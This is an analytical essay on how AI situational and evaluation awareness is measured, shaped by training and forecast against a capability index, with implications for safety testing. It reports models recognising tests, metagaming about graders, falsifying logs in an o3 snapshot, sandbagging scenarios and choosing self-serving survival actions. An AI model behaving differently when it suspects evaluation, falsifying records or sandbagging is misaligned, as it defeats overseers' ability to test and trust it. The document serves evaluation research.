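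Base models also have trouble with question format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The base model therefore received plain text, while the chat model received chat-formatted text. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effects of training and format, and suggests giving the base model a few worked examples in a matching format instead.

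The same problem could affect SAD, where a base model that can't follow the format scores at chance level. Chat tuning would then raise the score just by getting the model to answer in the right format. Laine and colleagues found that general-knowledge scores didn't improve, which counts against this explanation because answering in the right format should help on those tests too. But evaluators often give base models several worked examples on knowledge tests, which would remove the problem on those tests but not on SAD. In the 37-model study of evaluation awareness, tuning improved models' answers without strengthening their probe signals, which also suggests that tuning may affect answers more than knowledge.

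### Teaching a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models directly on one part of situational awareness. They recorded how a model responded to short prompts, then fine-tuned it on questions about those responses. For example, if a model would continue a list of animals with "otter", the right answer to a question about the second character of its response is "t". The model must answer without writing out any reasoning.

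Each model received 30,000 training examples from six datasets and took tests on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. Some of this gain probably came from a greater willingness to answer. Untrained models refused about half of the questions about their hypothetical behaviour, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong. If GPT-4o refused half, it must have been right on about 65 percent of the questions it did answer, which is more than it managed after training. (GPT-4o's own refusal rate may have been lower, and the questions it answered may have been easier.)

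Refusals had little effect on the main comparison in "Looking Inward", because both models had been fine-tuned and rarely refused. After training on as many examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour as Llama had received about itself, GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8 percent accuracy, while Llama predicted its own with 48.5 percent. With the roles reversed, Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted its own with 49.4 percent. A difference in general capability can't explain why each model predicted itself better than the other model did, because it could give only one of them an advantage.

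General capability may still be necessary. GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself, and Binder and colleagues suspect that it was too weak for the multi-step reasoning involved. The advantage also disappeared on a more practical task, predicting whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent. When asked about longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

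They then ran SAD on three versions of GPT-4o. The control had extra training on similar tasks, but with examples in each prompt, so that it could learn the tasks without having to predict itself.

| Version of GPT-4o | SAD total | SAD total with situating prompt | Predict Tokens task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Trained to predict itself | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

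The training raised the score on Predict Tokens, the SAD task most similar to the training, by 15 points over the control. The control was trained in a similar way, so a difference in general capability is unlikely to explain the gap. This is good evidence that training can change one part of situational awareness while capability stays about the same.

The improvement does not show in the total score. If SAD's 16 tasks count equally, a 15-point gain on one of them adds less than one point to the total, and slightly lower scores on the other tasks cancelled it out. A residual calculated from the total would therefore have missed the effect of this training. There is also no sign that learning to predict its own words made GPT-4o better at the rest of SAD, although one would expect such an improvement if all the tasks drew on a single ability.

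The situating prompt, which does not change the model, raised the total by 3 to 5 points, more than either kind of training did.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This could easily encourage a model to think about how its work will be scored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for this effect in the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, their study from OpenAI and Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour), compares snapshots from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training.

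Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Over a stretch of training that included no alignment tasks, the share of responses to these tests mentioning that this might be an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In one test, Log Falsification, the model records values that exceed a permitted limit, which may lead it to falsify them. As training went on, more of its responses discussed oversight or scoring that the scenario hadn't mentioned, but its reasoning stayed about the same length. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call such reasoning "metagaming", a category that includes more than statements that a scenario is a test.

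General capability, however, is much harder to rule out. The training was meant to make the model more capable, and it presumably did. A more capable model might notice more clues that a scenario is artificial, which could explain the rise from 2 to 20.6 percent. Without a capability score for each snapshot, it is impossible to calculate how much of the increase general capability does not explain.

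One comparison suggests that the training changed something other than the ability to recognise a test. In the Sandbagging QA test, the prompt states outright that the model is under evaluation. One version says that a high score will prevent the model's deployment, and the other says that a low score will. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version. Neither version required the model to recognise a test, so the increase seems to reflect more attention to the consequences of the result.

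The later stages of training, which included alignment training, had very different effects across tests. The table shows the share of responses that contained metagaming.

| Test | After capability training (%) | Released o3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9 | 2.7 |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5 | 54.5 |
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1 | 58.3 |

A change in general capability would be unlikely to cut the rate to almost nothing on one test and more than double it on another. These results are therefore better evidence than the earlier rise that training has a separate effect. But the fall on Log Falsification may not mean that the model stopped thinking about oversight. Its rate of misaligned actions on that test also fell, from 95.2 to 0.7 percent, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to mention the oversight.

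They also describe an o3 snapshot that wrongly answered a SAD question about whether the question was part of how developers oversee its behaviour. In real use, they found metagaming in about 0.03 percent of a sample of ChatGPT responses, and the model showed no awareness of being in deployment in any of the confirmed cases. Reinforcement learning may therefore teach a model to think about graders without making it better at telling when one is present.

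### One open model, stage by stage

The developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, published checkpoints from every stage of its training, so researchers can see when remarks about testing appear. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave the checkpoints 444 safety prompts, such as harmful requests, and sampled eight responses to each prompt. They used a language model to classify whether the reasoning in each response raised the possibility that Olmo 3 was being evaluated.

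At the end of pretraining, such remarks appeared in only about 1.2 percent of responses with reasoning. They became common during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after DPO, and rose again during reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. During RLVR, the rate grew by about half on average across five benchmarks. An earlier study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that the rate roughly doubled between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which differs only in having had about three more weeks of RLVR.

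Supervised fine-tuning seems to work mostly through imitation. DeepSeek R1 wrote the example answers, and in 21 percent of its answers to a sample of 6,735 safety prompts, it mentioned that the prompt might be a test. R1 is the model whose SAD-mini score was far below what its capability predicted. That low score may be an error, but R1's habit of mentioning tests clearly doesn't guarantee a high score on questions about itself. A model can also copy the habit without learning anything new about its situation.

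The effect of DPO is harder to explain. The model mentioned possible tests less often after DPO, even though 8 percent of the preferred answers in the training pairs did so, compared with 1.6 percent of the rejected answers to the same prompts. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because even the preferred answers mentioned tests less often than the answers used for fine-tuning. This is plausible but not fully convincing, because DPO trains on the contrast between the two answers, and the preferred answers mentioned tests more often than the rejected ones. Perhaps the model moved towards the overall style of the preferred answers, most of which don't mention tests. The datasets that Bharadwaj and Kirk examined are also labelled as those for the 7B model, whereas their main results come from the 32B version.

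The table includes other measurements of the same stages, which help check both the pattern and the role of capability. The second and third columns show how often Heidari and colleagues found remarks about testing in responses to 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. The last column shows how well Olmo distinguishes sound descriptions of a research method from incoherent ones, as measured in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge sources.

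| Stage | Remarks, 7B (%) | Remarks, 32B (%) | Judging methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.9 | not measured |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.44 |
| DPO | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.39 |
| RLVR (Olmo 3) | 3.2 | 6.1 | 0.53 |
| Longer RLVR (Olmo 3.1) | not measured | not measured | 0.61 |

Bharadwaj and Kirk found that remarks about testing fall with DPO, rise with RLVR and rise further with more RLVR. Skill at judging research methods follows the same pattern, though it has no obvious connection to situational awareness. Capability therefore probably changed across these stages, so the Olmo results can't show that RLVR raises awareness more than it raises general ability. But one skill isn't enough to measure general capability, and a second skill in the same study, noticing fabricated statistics, stayed close to zero throughout.

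Awareness and capability are most likely to have moved in different directions during DPO. In Bharadwaj and Kirk's results, DPO reduced remarks about testing, but in the previous Olmo generation it improved the 1B model's average benchmark score. The reduction may depend on the prompts. Heidari and colleagues found a reduction in the 7B model but not in the 32B model, where the rise from 3.4 to 3.8 percent could easily be chance.

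Their probes suggest that the later training stages changed how often the model mentions tests more than how it represents them. After supervised fine-tuning, the probe's direction in the model's activations hardly moved, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between stages (1 means the same direction). The probe also separated tests from real use about equally well across these stages, while the 32B model's remarks about testing nearly doubled.

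### Removing text about AI from pretraining

If models learn about themselves mainly by reading about AI, removing that text should lower their SAD scores and leave most other scores unchanged. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models suitable for this test. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and for one of them used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI from the pretraining data. The filter flagged 9.3 percent of the documents, which they replaced with others from the same collection, so the total amount of text stayed the same.

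Removing the text had little effect on general capability. After identical chat training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven benchmarks and the unfiltered model 0.49. The largest drop was on a test of spelling and characters, from 0.33 to 0.28.

Filtering the training data did affect how the models behaved when told that they were AI systems. Claude Opus 4.5 generated 4,174 questions from texts about AI safety. In each question, an AI has to choose between an action its developers would want and one that serves its own power or survival. On the main set of questions, the unfiltered base model chose the self-serving action 45 percent of the time, and the filtered one 31 percent. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, instead of filtering, lowered the rate to 9 percent, although average capability was 2 to 4 points lower after chat training.

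This is strong evidence that text about AI can change what a model does in the role of an AI while barely changing its capability. It isn't evidence about situational awareness, because the study's main tests measure choices and personality traits. A model could choose or reject the cooperative action regardless of how much it knows about how developers train it.

Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could run SAD on the filtered and unfiltered versions. The results might be hard to interpret. The models often perform about as well as Llama 2, whose 7B versions scored between 39 and 47 percent on SAD-mini. Guessing gets about 40 percent, so there would be little room for the score to drop. The filter was also designed to keep basic knowledge about AI, and chat training could restore some of what it removed. Testing the models before and after chat training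 would help separate these effects.

### Telling a model what it is

A model specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave and what it should say about itself. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, covers how well the model adheres to that constitution. A developer can give a model its specification in at least three ways: by putting parts of it in the prompt, by training the model on conversations that follow it, or by training the model on documents that describe how the model behaves.

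Any of these could raise SAD scores without improving the model's reasoning. If a question asks which company created the model, or whether it can remember a conversation with another user, a model that has read the answer only needs to recall it and recognise that it applies to itself. Similarly, Binder and colleagues don't count the statement "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" as introspection, because the fine-tuning data or the prompt probably contains it.

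The effect could be large enough to produce a typical residual in the ECI comparison, where the seven models were usually about 3.7 points from the fitted line. The facts questions make up half of SAD-mini's questions and two of its five tasks. If a specification raised a model's accuracy on them by 10 points and changed nothing else, the total would rise by 4 points if tasks count equally, or 5 if questions do.

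The pattern of scores across tasks could help identify such an effect. A model that learns its name and maker from a document should score higher on facts, and perhaps on influence, but this knowledge should help it little in predicting its own next word or deciding whether an unfamiliar snippet comes from a test. A specification that describes how developers test models might improve the stage scores too.

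Berglund and colleagues' experiments with made-up chatbots show that training on documents alone can have this kind of effect. Without fine-tuning, a GPT-3 base model behaved as a chatbot's description required only 2 percent of the time. After fine-tuning, larger models did better, both when one document contained everything they needed and when they had to combine information from two.

This last result makes residuals harder to interpret. If more capable models learn more from the same documents, training on a specification would raise strong models' scores more than weak models' scores. SAD scores would then rise with general capability, and the correlation would look like evidence of a single ability even though the documents had supplied the facts. A small residual therefore doesn't show that training on a specification had no effect.

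Testing this properly would require two copies of one base model with the same chat training. One copy would also train on documents about its identity, maker and circumstances, and the other on an equal amount of unrelated text. One could then compare the two on SAD and on a broad set of capability benchmarks.

### Whether different training ends at the same level

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that modern training produces evaluation awareness by default. He points out that Claude Opus 4.5 ended up about as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mention being tested, despite a different training procedure. If very different training reliably led to the same level of awareness, the details of training would matter much less than this section has suggested.

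Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 supports his description but makes the conclusion less clear. Anthropic suspected that certain training environments had made Sonnet 4.5 more aware of evaluations, and removed them for Opus 4.5. In particular, it never trained Opus 4.5 on scenarios designed to offer a chance to do something seriously harmful. An early snapshot mentioned testing less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but the rate rose to a similar level by the end of training.

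Anthropic suspects that another part of the training was at least partly responsible. It had trained Opus 4.5 to think more carefully about why a user might be making a request, which probably made the model more likely to consider testing as a possible reason. If so, one training choice reduced the remarks and another increased them again. The similar final levels would then be partly a coincidence, and we could learn little from them about what happens by default.

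Opus 4.5 is also the more capable model, according to Anthropic's own tests. If awareness normally rises with capability, equal awareness means that Opus 4.5 scored lower relative to its capability than Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic's experiments on the models' activations are consistent with this. When Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with being tested, misaligned behaviour increased moderately in Sonnet 4.5, but only slightly in Opus 4.5, and only in a few settings. Anthropic infers that being evaluated is less salient to Opus 4.5, though it used somewhat different methods for the two models.

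Hobbhahn's other example is harder to attribute to a particular training choice. In a small experiment on reducing deceptive behaviour, his team removed every training example in which the model mentioned being evaluated, but such mentions still became more common during training. The increase therefore didn't come from directly copying those examples, though the training tasks themselves might have caused it by rewarding the model for looking for hidden purposes in a prompt.

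He also notes that the awareness in the o3 snapshots seems to have come from capability training, while in Sonnet 4.5 it seems to have come mostly from alignment training. He suggests that these may be different forms of awareness, which would fit poorly with the idea of one common outcome.

Results from later Claude models also suggest that capability doesn't determine how often a model makes these remarks. Anthropic reports significantly more of them from Sonnet 5 than from previous models, although it describes recent Opus and Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet 5. But the measurements can conflict. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, an outside review, notes that Opus 4.8 mentioned evaluation more than Opus 4.7 and Mythos did on one of Anthropic's measures, while data from Petri, an automated testing tool, showed the reverse. Anthropic apparently believes the Petri result is wrong.

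### Other explanations for a residual

A residual can also arise without any difference in self-knowledge. The simplest cause is noise, which depends only partly on the number of test questions. Two training runs with the same data and methods can produce somewhat different models, so a residual may reflect luck in one run. Binder and colleagues dismissed a one-point gain on another of their tests partly for this reason. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours of processor time for each pretraining run, so they pretrained each model only once and couldn't measure how much their results would vary between runs.

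Contamination can push a residual in either direction. A model that has seen SAD's questions will score too high on SAD, while a model that has seen the capability benchmarks will look more capable than it is, which makes its SAD score look too low. Public test questions end up in training data, sometimes intentionally. In a correction to the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic said it had trained the model on the public training and test questions of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. The reported scores were unaffected because they came from questions Anthropic had not trained on.

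A claim in a model's output that it has seen a task before is poor evidence of contamination. Claims to remember similar tasks were common in the output of OpenAI's o3 snapshots, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that these memories may be hallucinations.

Refusals can lower a model's score even when it knows the answers. Suppose a model would get 80 percent of a set of four-option questions right if it answered them all, but it refuses a random fifth of them, and each refusal earns the same credit as a random guess. Its expected score is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 25, or 69 percent, which is 11 points lower. Chat training could easily cause such refusals by teaching a model to say that, as a language model, it can't predict its own behaviour. Training it to answer would then raise the score without adding any knowledge, so studies should report the number of invalid answers alongside the score.

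The wording and layout of the prompt can matter as much as the training. GPT-4o gained 3 to 5 points from the situating prompt, which is about the size of a typical residual in the SAD-mini comparison. The prompt can have a much larger effect on whether models remark on being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that evaluation awareness disappeared, even in capable models, when instructions to reflect on their own thinking were removed from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A study that gave such instructions to only one of two models could therefore find a large difference in awareness that was unrelated to their training.

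## What a separate trend would add to a forecast

A forecaster could predict how situationally aware next year's models will be by extrapolating awareness scores directly, or by extrapolating general capability and converting the result into an expected awareness score. If the second method is at least as accurate, forecasters don't need a separate awareness trend, although the scores may still be useful for other purposes.

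### What each forecast needs

A direct forecast fits a line or curve to awareness scores by release date. It requires no assumptions about capability, but it needs several years of scores from the same test with the same settings, and few such series exist. TakeOverBench considered using Google DeepMind's situational-awareness evaluation instead of SAD, but the DeepMind evaluation has only 11 tasks, too few to show gradual progress, and no regularly updated leaderboard either.

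A two-step forecast needs a trend in the capability index and a group of models with scores on both scales. The trend is easy to get, since Epoch AI publishes ECI values for more than 150 models. Converting ECI values to SAD-mini scores is harder, because only 18 of those models could be matched with SAD-mini scores. The conversion also works only if the relationship between the two scores stays the same for future models.

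The error in a two-step forecast comes partly from misjudging capability and partly from the residual. Ignoring uncertainty in the fitted line itself, and with b as the line's slope,

typical error = √((b × error in ECI)² + (typical residual)²)

Epoch AI's trend predicts an ECI of 168.6 for a model that sets a new record in late November 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 165.0 to 174.7, or a standard deviation of about 3 points. At the slope of 0.80 from the seven-model comparison, that uncertainty adds about 2.4 percentage points of error to a forecast of the situational awareness score. Combining it with the comparison's typical residual of 3.7 gives a typical error of √(2.4² + 3.7²), or about 4.4 percentage points. A perfect forecast of capability would reduce this only to 3.7.

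Most of the error therefore comes from the residual, so a separate trend would help mainly by predicting residuals. It could do that only if residuals persisted from one model to the next. If the residuals of successive models from one developer correlated at 0.5, knowing the last one would reduce the typical residual error from 3.7 to 3.2 points. The seven models show little sign of such persistence. OpenAI's residual was −6.3 for GPT-4o and +4.2 for o1-preview, which came out four months later, so the first would not have helped forecast the second.

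### How accurate such forecasts have been

The fairest way to compare the two methods is to fit both to models released earlier, predict the scores of those released later and compare the errors. Splitting the models at random would make both methods look more accurate than they are, because a forecast for a 2024 model could use data from 2025.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used this approach to compare six forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. After dividing the models into four groups by date, they fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The two-step methods used a straight line to predict a capability measure from date or training compute, then an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from that measure.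 The capability measure was either a Chatbot Arena rating or the first principal component of the other benchmarks.

The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for models that were at the frontier when they came out.

| Capability measure used | Forecast from release date | Forecast from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct forecast) | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
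| First principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using the first principal component as an intermediate step reduced the error of forecasts from release date by about a third. But adding a capability measure doesn't always help, since forecasting from compute through the Chatbot Arena rating gave the worst result of all. Pimpale and colleagues also caution that there were few frontier models and that some test periods covered only two months, so we can infer little from these errors about forecasts a year ahead.

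The six benchmarks are also ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. Two-step forecasts should work well for those but may work less well for a test that depends partly on what developers teach models about themselves. Ho and colleagues make a similar point about their own index, suggesting that it may be better to extrapolate a benchmark's scores directly when the benchmark depends on skills that a single number doesn't capture.

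Test settings can affect a forecast more than the choice of method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple software, and 62.2 percent with the best public system. The researchers therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54 percent for simple set-ups and 87 percent for the best ones. SAD could have a smaller version of this problem if only some of the models in a series received the situating prompt.

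SAD-mini allows a small version of the same test. The forecasts below use only the six models from 2023 and 2024 in the seven-model comparison. The direct forecast fits their scores to release dates. The two-step forecast fits their ECI values to release dates, then their scores to ECI.

| Held-out model | Actual score (%) | Direct forecast (%) | Two-step forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 56 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
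| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 76.9 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

The two-step forecast is slightly better for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with a typical error of 2.5 points compared with 3.9. Including R1 raises both errors to about 10 points and removes the advantage. Three models are far too few to decide between the methods, especially since R1's score may be wrong. The two-step forecast also benefits a little from hindsight, because Epoch AI estimates all its ECI values together, so later results can shift the values of older models.

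### A forecast that runs into the ceiling

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85 percent on SAD-mini in November 2025. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At the fitted slope of 0.80, that is about 11 points a year on SAD-mini, so a comparable model a year later should score about 96 percent. A slope of 0.95 would give about 13 points a year and a score of 98 percent. Seven models are too few to distinguish between these slopes, since the 95 percent interval for the fitted slope runs from about 0.3 to 1.3. At the upper end of that interval, the forecast would be 103 percent.

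Forecasting SAD-mini scores directly gives a similar answer. Five models from GPT-4 onwards each set a new record on the test. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 9.4 points a year and reaches 94 percent in late November 2026.

Neither line can stay accurate for long. The line that predicts SAD-mini scores from ECI reaches 100 percent at an ECI of about 172, which models would reach in early 2027 on Epoch AI's trend. A straight line assumes that each additional ECI point adds the same number of correct answers, but a model that already answers nearly every question correctly has few more to get right.

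A logistic curve flattens as the score approaches the maximum. Fitting one to the same seven models, with SAD-mini's guessing level of about 40 percent as its starting point, gives

expected score = 40 + 60 / (1 + e^(−0.055 × (ECI − 134.3)))

Across the seven models, this curve and the straight line never differ by more than about 0.2 percentage points, so the existing scores can't show which is right. But at an ECI of 168.6, the line predicts 97 percent and the curve predicts 92. On the curve, another 14 points of ECI would add only about 4 points to the score, rather than 11.

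The curve's prediction depends heavily on the assumed ceiling, which the current data barely test. Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can keep even an excellent model below 100 percent. If flawed questions limited SAD-mini scores to 92 percent, a curve fitted to the same models would predict about 88 percent instead.

The total score also doesn't show which abilities a forecast is about. Suppose the next model answers every question about facts and influence correctly and all five tasks count equally. A total of 92 percent would then require an average of 80 percent on the two stages tasks, while 97 percent would require 92.5 percent. Two forecasts that differ by five points on the total would therefore differ by 12.5 points on how well models recognise testing, training and real use. Forecasting each task separately would be much more informative, but TakeOverBench publishes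 only totals.

Saturation also makes a trend hard to see. The ends of Epoch AI's interval for November 2026 differ by almost ten ECI points, or about eight months of progress. On the curve, they correspond to scores of 91 and 94 percent, a gap no larger than a typical residual. If the next two record-setting models scored 91 and 94 percent, we couldn't tell whether capability had risen substantially or the second model just had a higher residual.

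Forecast dates also become very uncertain as scores approach a benchmark's maximum. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best systems would reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. When scores are rising slowly, a small error in the predicted score can shift the forecast date by many months.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, excludes benchmarks that no longer separate recent models. Its rule requires at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024, and a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points among the later models. By this rule, SAD-mini is already a poor basis for a trend. It has only five later scores in TakeOverBench's table, and their standard deviation falls from about 11 points to about 6 without R1.

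Tracking situational awareness over a long period would therefore require a series of increasingly hard tests, linked by models scored on both the old and new ones, as in ECI. Nobody seems to have enough overlapping results to do this, and a harder test might measure a different part of situational awareness.

### The case for one index

The main argument for relying on a capability index is that it already captures most of what a separate trend would show. SAD-mini correlates with ECI at 0.86 across 18 models, even with R1 included. Epoch AI reports correlations as low as 0.46 between ECI and individual benchmarks that feed into it. If forecasters accept a single index for those benchmarks, it seems odd to track SAD-mini separately.

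Tracking more trends also produces more false alarms. If researchers test 20 unrelated, unchanged trends for a break, each with a 5 percent false-positive rate, they should expect one apparent break by chance. False alarms can occur even with a capability index. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method wrongly detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. The rate would probably be higher for a situational awareness series with only a handful of models a year.

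Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, including four that resemble paid professional work. Statistical tests found only one factor, which supports using a single index. But when Zhu withheld one of the work benchmarks and predicted its scores from the other eleven, three factors predicted them better than one. They reduced mean squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055), which is roughly 4 percent of the variance because the scores were standardised.

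That gain is modest, and it disappeared with another type of prediction method. Even if it carries over to situational awareness, it supports adding a few broad capability dimensions to the forecast rather than a separate awareness trend. A forecaster could use those dimensions without running SAD. Zhu didn't test situational awareness, though, so the study doesn't show how much of the residual those dimensions would explain.

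Any weakness in a single index also carries over to every forecast made from it. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the following year, because reasoning models sped up progress. Epoch AI estimates that the earlier trend for non-reasoning models was only 6 ECI points a year. At that rate, the two-step method would have predicted about 5 points a year on SAD-mini instead of 11. The same change in trend would have affected a forecast made directly from awareness scores, with even less data available to detect it.

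### Why one model's level can matter more than the trend

The case for separate tracking is strongest when someone has to make a decision about a particular model. O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* points out that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie decisions about deployment and safeguards to risk thresholds, and that test results inform those decisions. A model that recognises a test could hide a dangerous ability or appear better behaved than it is. The developer therefore needs to know how well this model recognises tests, and the average for models of similar capability may not be an accurate enough estimate.

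Suppose a developer runs more realistic safety tests on any model that scores above 85 percent on an awareness test. Based on its general capability, a new model is predicted to score 80 percent, with a typical residual of 3.7 points. If residuals follow a normal distribution, the model still has about a 9 percent chance of scoring above 85. Running the awareness test would leave much less doubt, even though capability predicts most of the variation between models.

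Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much evaluation awareness can limit a safety test. Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026. According to the system card published that month, Apollo Research had received an early version on 24 January and another on 26 January. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment and said that its testing shouldn't count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

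The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the same model over three working days and compared it with two earlier Claude models. The table adds their ECI values. In the paired test, the model received two conversations and had to identify the evaluation, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Model | ECI | Mentioned being evaluated (%) | Correct in paired test (%) | Recognised a single evaluation (%) |
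|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 11.4 | 62 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 11.0 | 72 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 2.3 | 80 | 45.5 |

Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests than its predecessors but mentioned them much less often, so anyone who tracked only verbalised evaluation awareness would have misjudged its ability. The rate of mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent in less than three months, while ECI rose by only 5 points. A capability forecast wouldn't have predicted that fall, and neither would the trend in mentions, because the previous two models had almost the same rate.

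This is a good reason to measure the disposition again for every release, but it doesn't suggest that a separate trend would forecast it, because the rate depends partly on training choices that outsiders usually don't learn about in advance. A forecaster who says the next rate could be 2 or 20 percent may be more useful than one who extrapolates from two or three models.

Accuracy in the paired test, by contrast, rose steadily with ECI. Three models from one developer can't establish a relationship, but if capability did predict this accuracy perfectly, the residual would be zero and the test would add no information about which models recognise evaluations best. The result would still be an important warning, because it would imply that more capable models will be harder to test. Evaluators could use the capability forecast to judge when they will need more realistic scenarios and start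 building them before the next model arrives. That would have been useful to Apollo Research, which received Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release.

The single-evaluation results are harder to interpret. Recognition fell slightly from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, then more than tripled with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 might be better at recognizing tests, or just more willing to call something a test. The published summary doesn't include how often the models wrongly labelled real conversations as evaluations, which we would need to separate these explanations.

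The two outside groups also differed on how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested. Apollo Research observed high levels, while the UK AI Security Institute found mentions in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Both can be right because their scenarios differed. Using the public version of Petri, Anthropic found more verbalised evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and other Claude models than in other developers' models.

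A low rate on one set of tests therefore doesn't guarantee that another set will work. Evaluators need to check how often the model recognises a particular safety test before relying on it. Neither ECI nor a general awareness score can replace this check. The problem continued after Opus 4.6. In its system card for Opus 4.8, a later and more capable model, Anthropic reported "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" despite improvements on most alignment measures.
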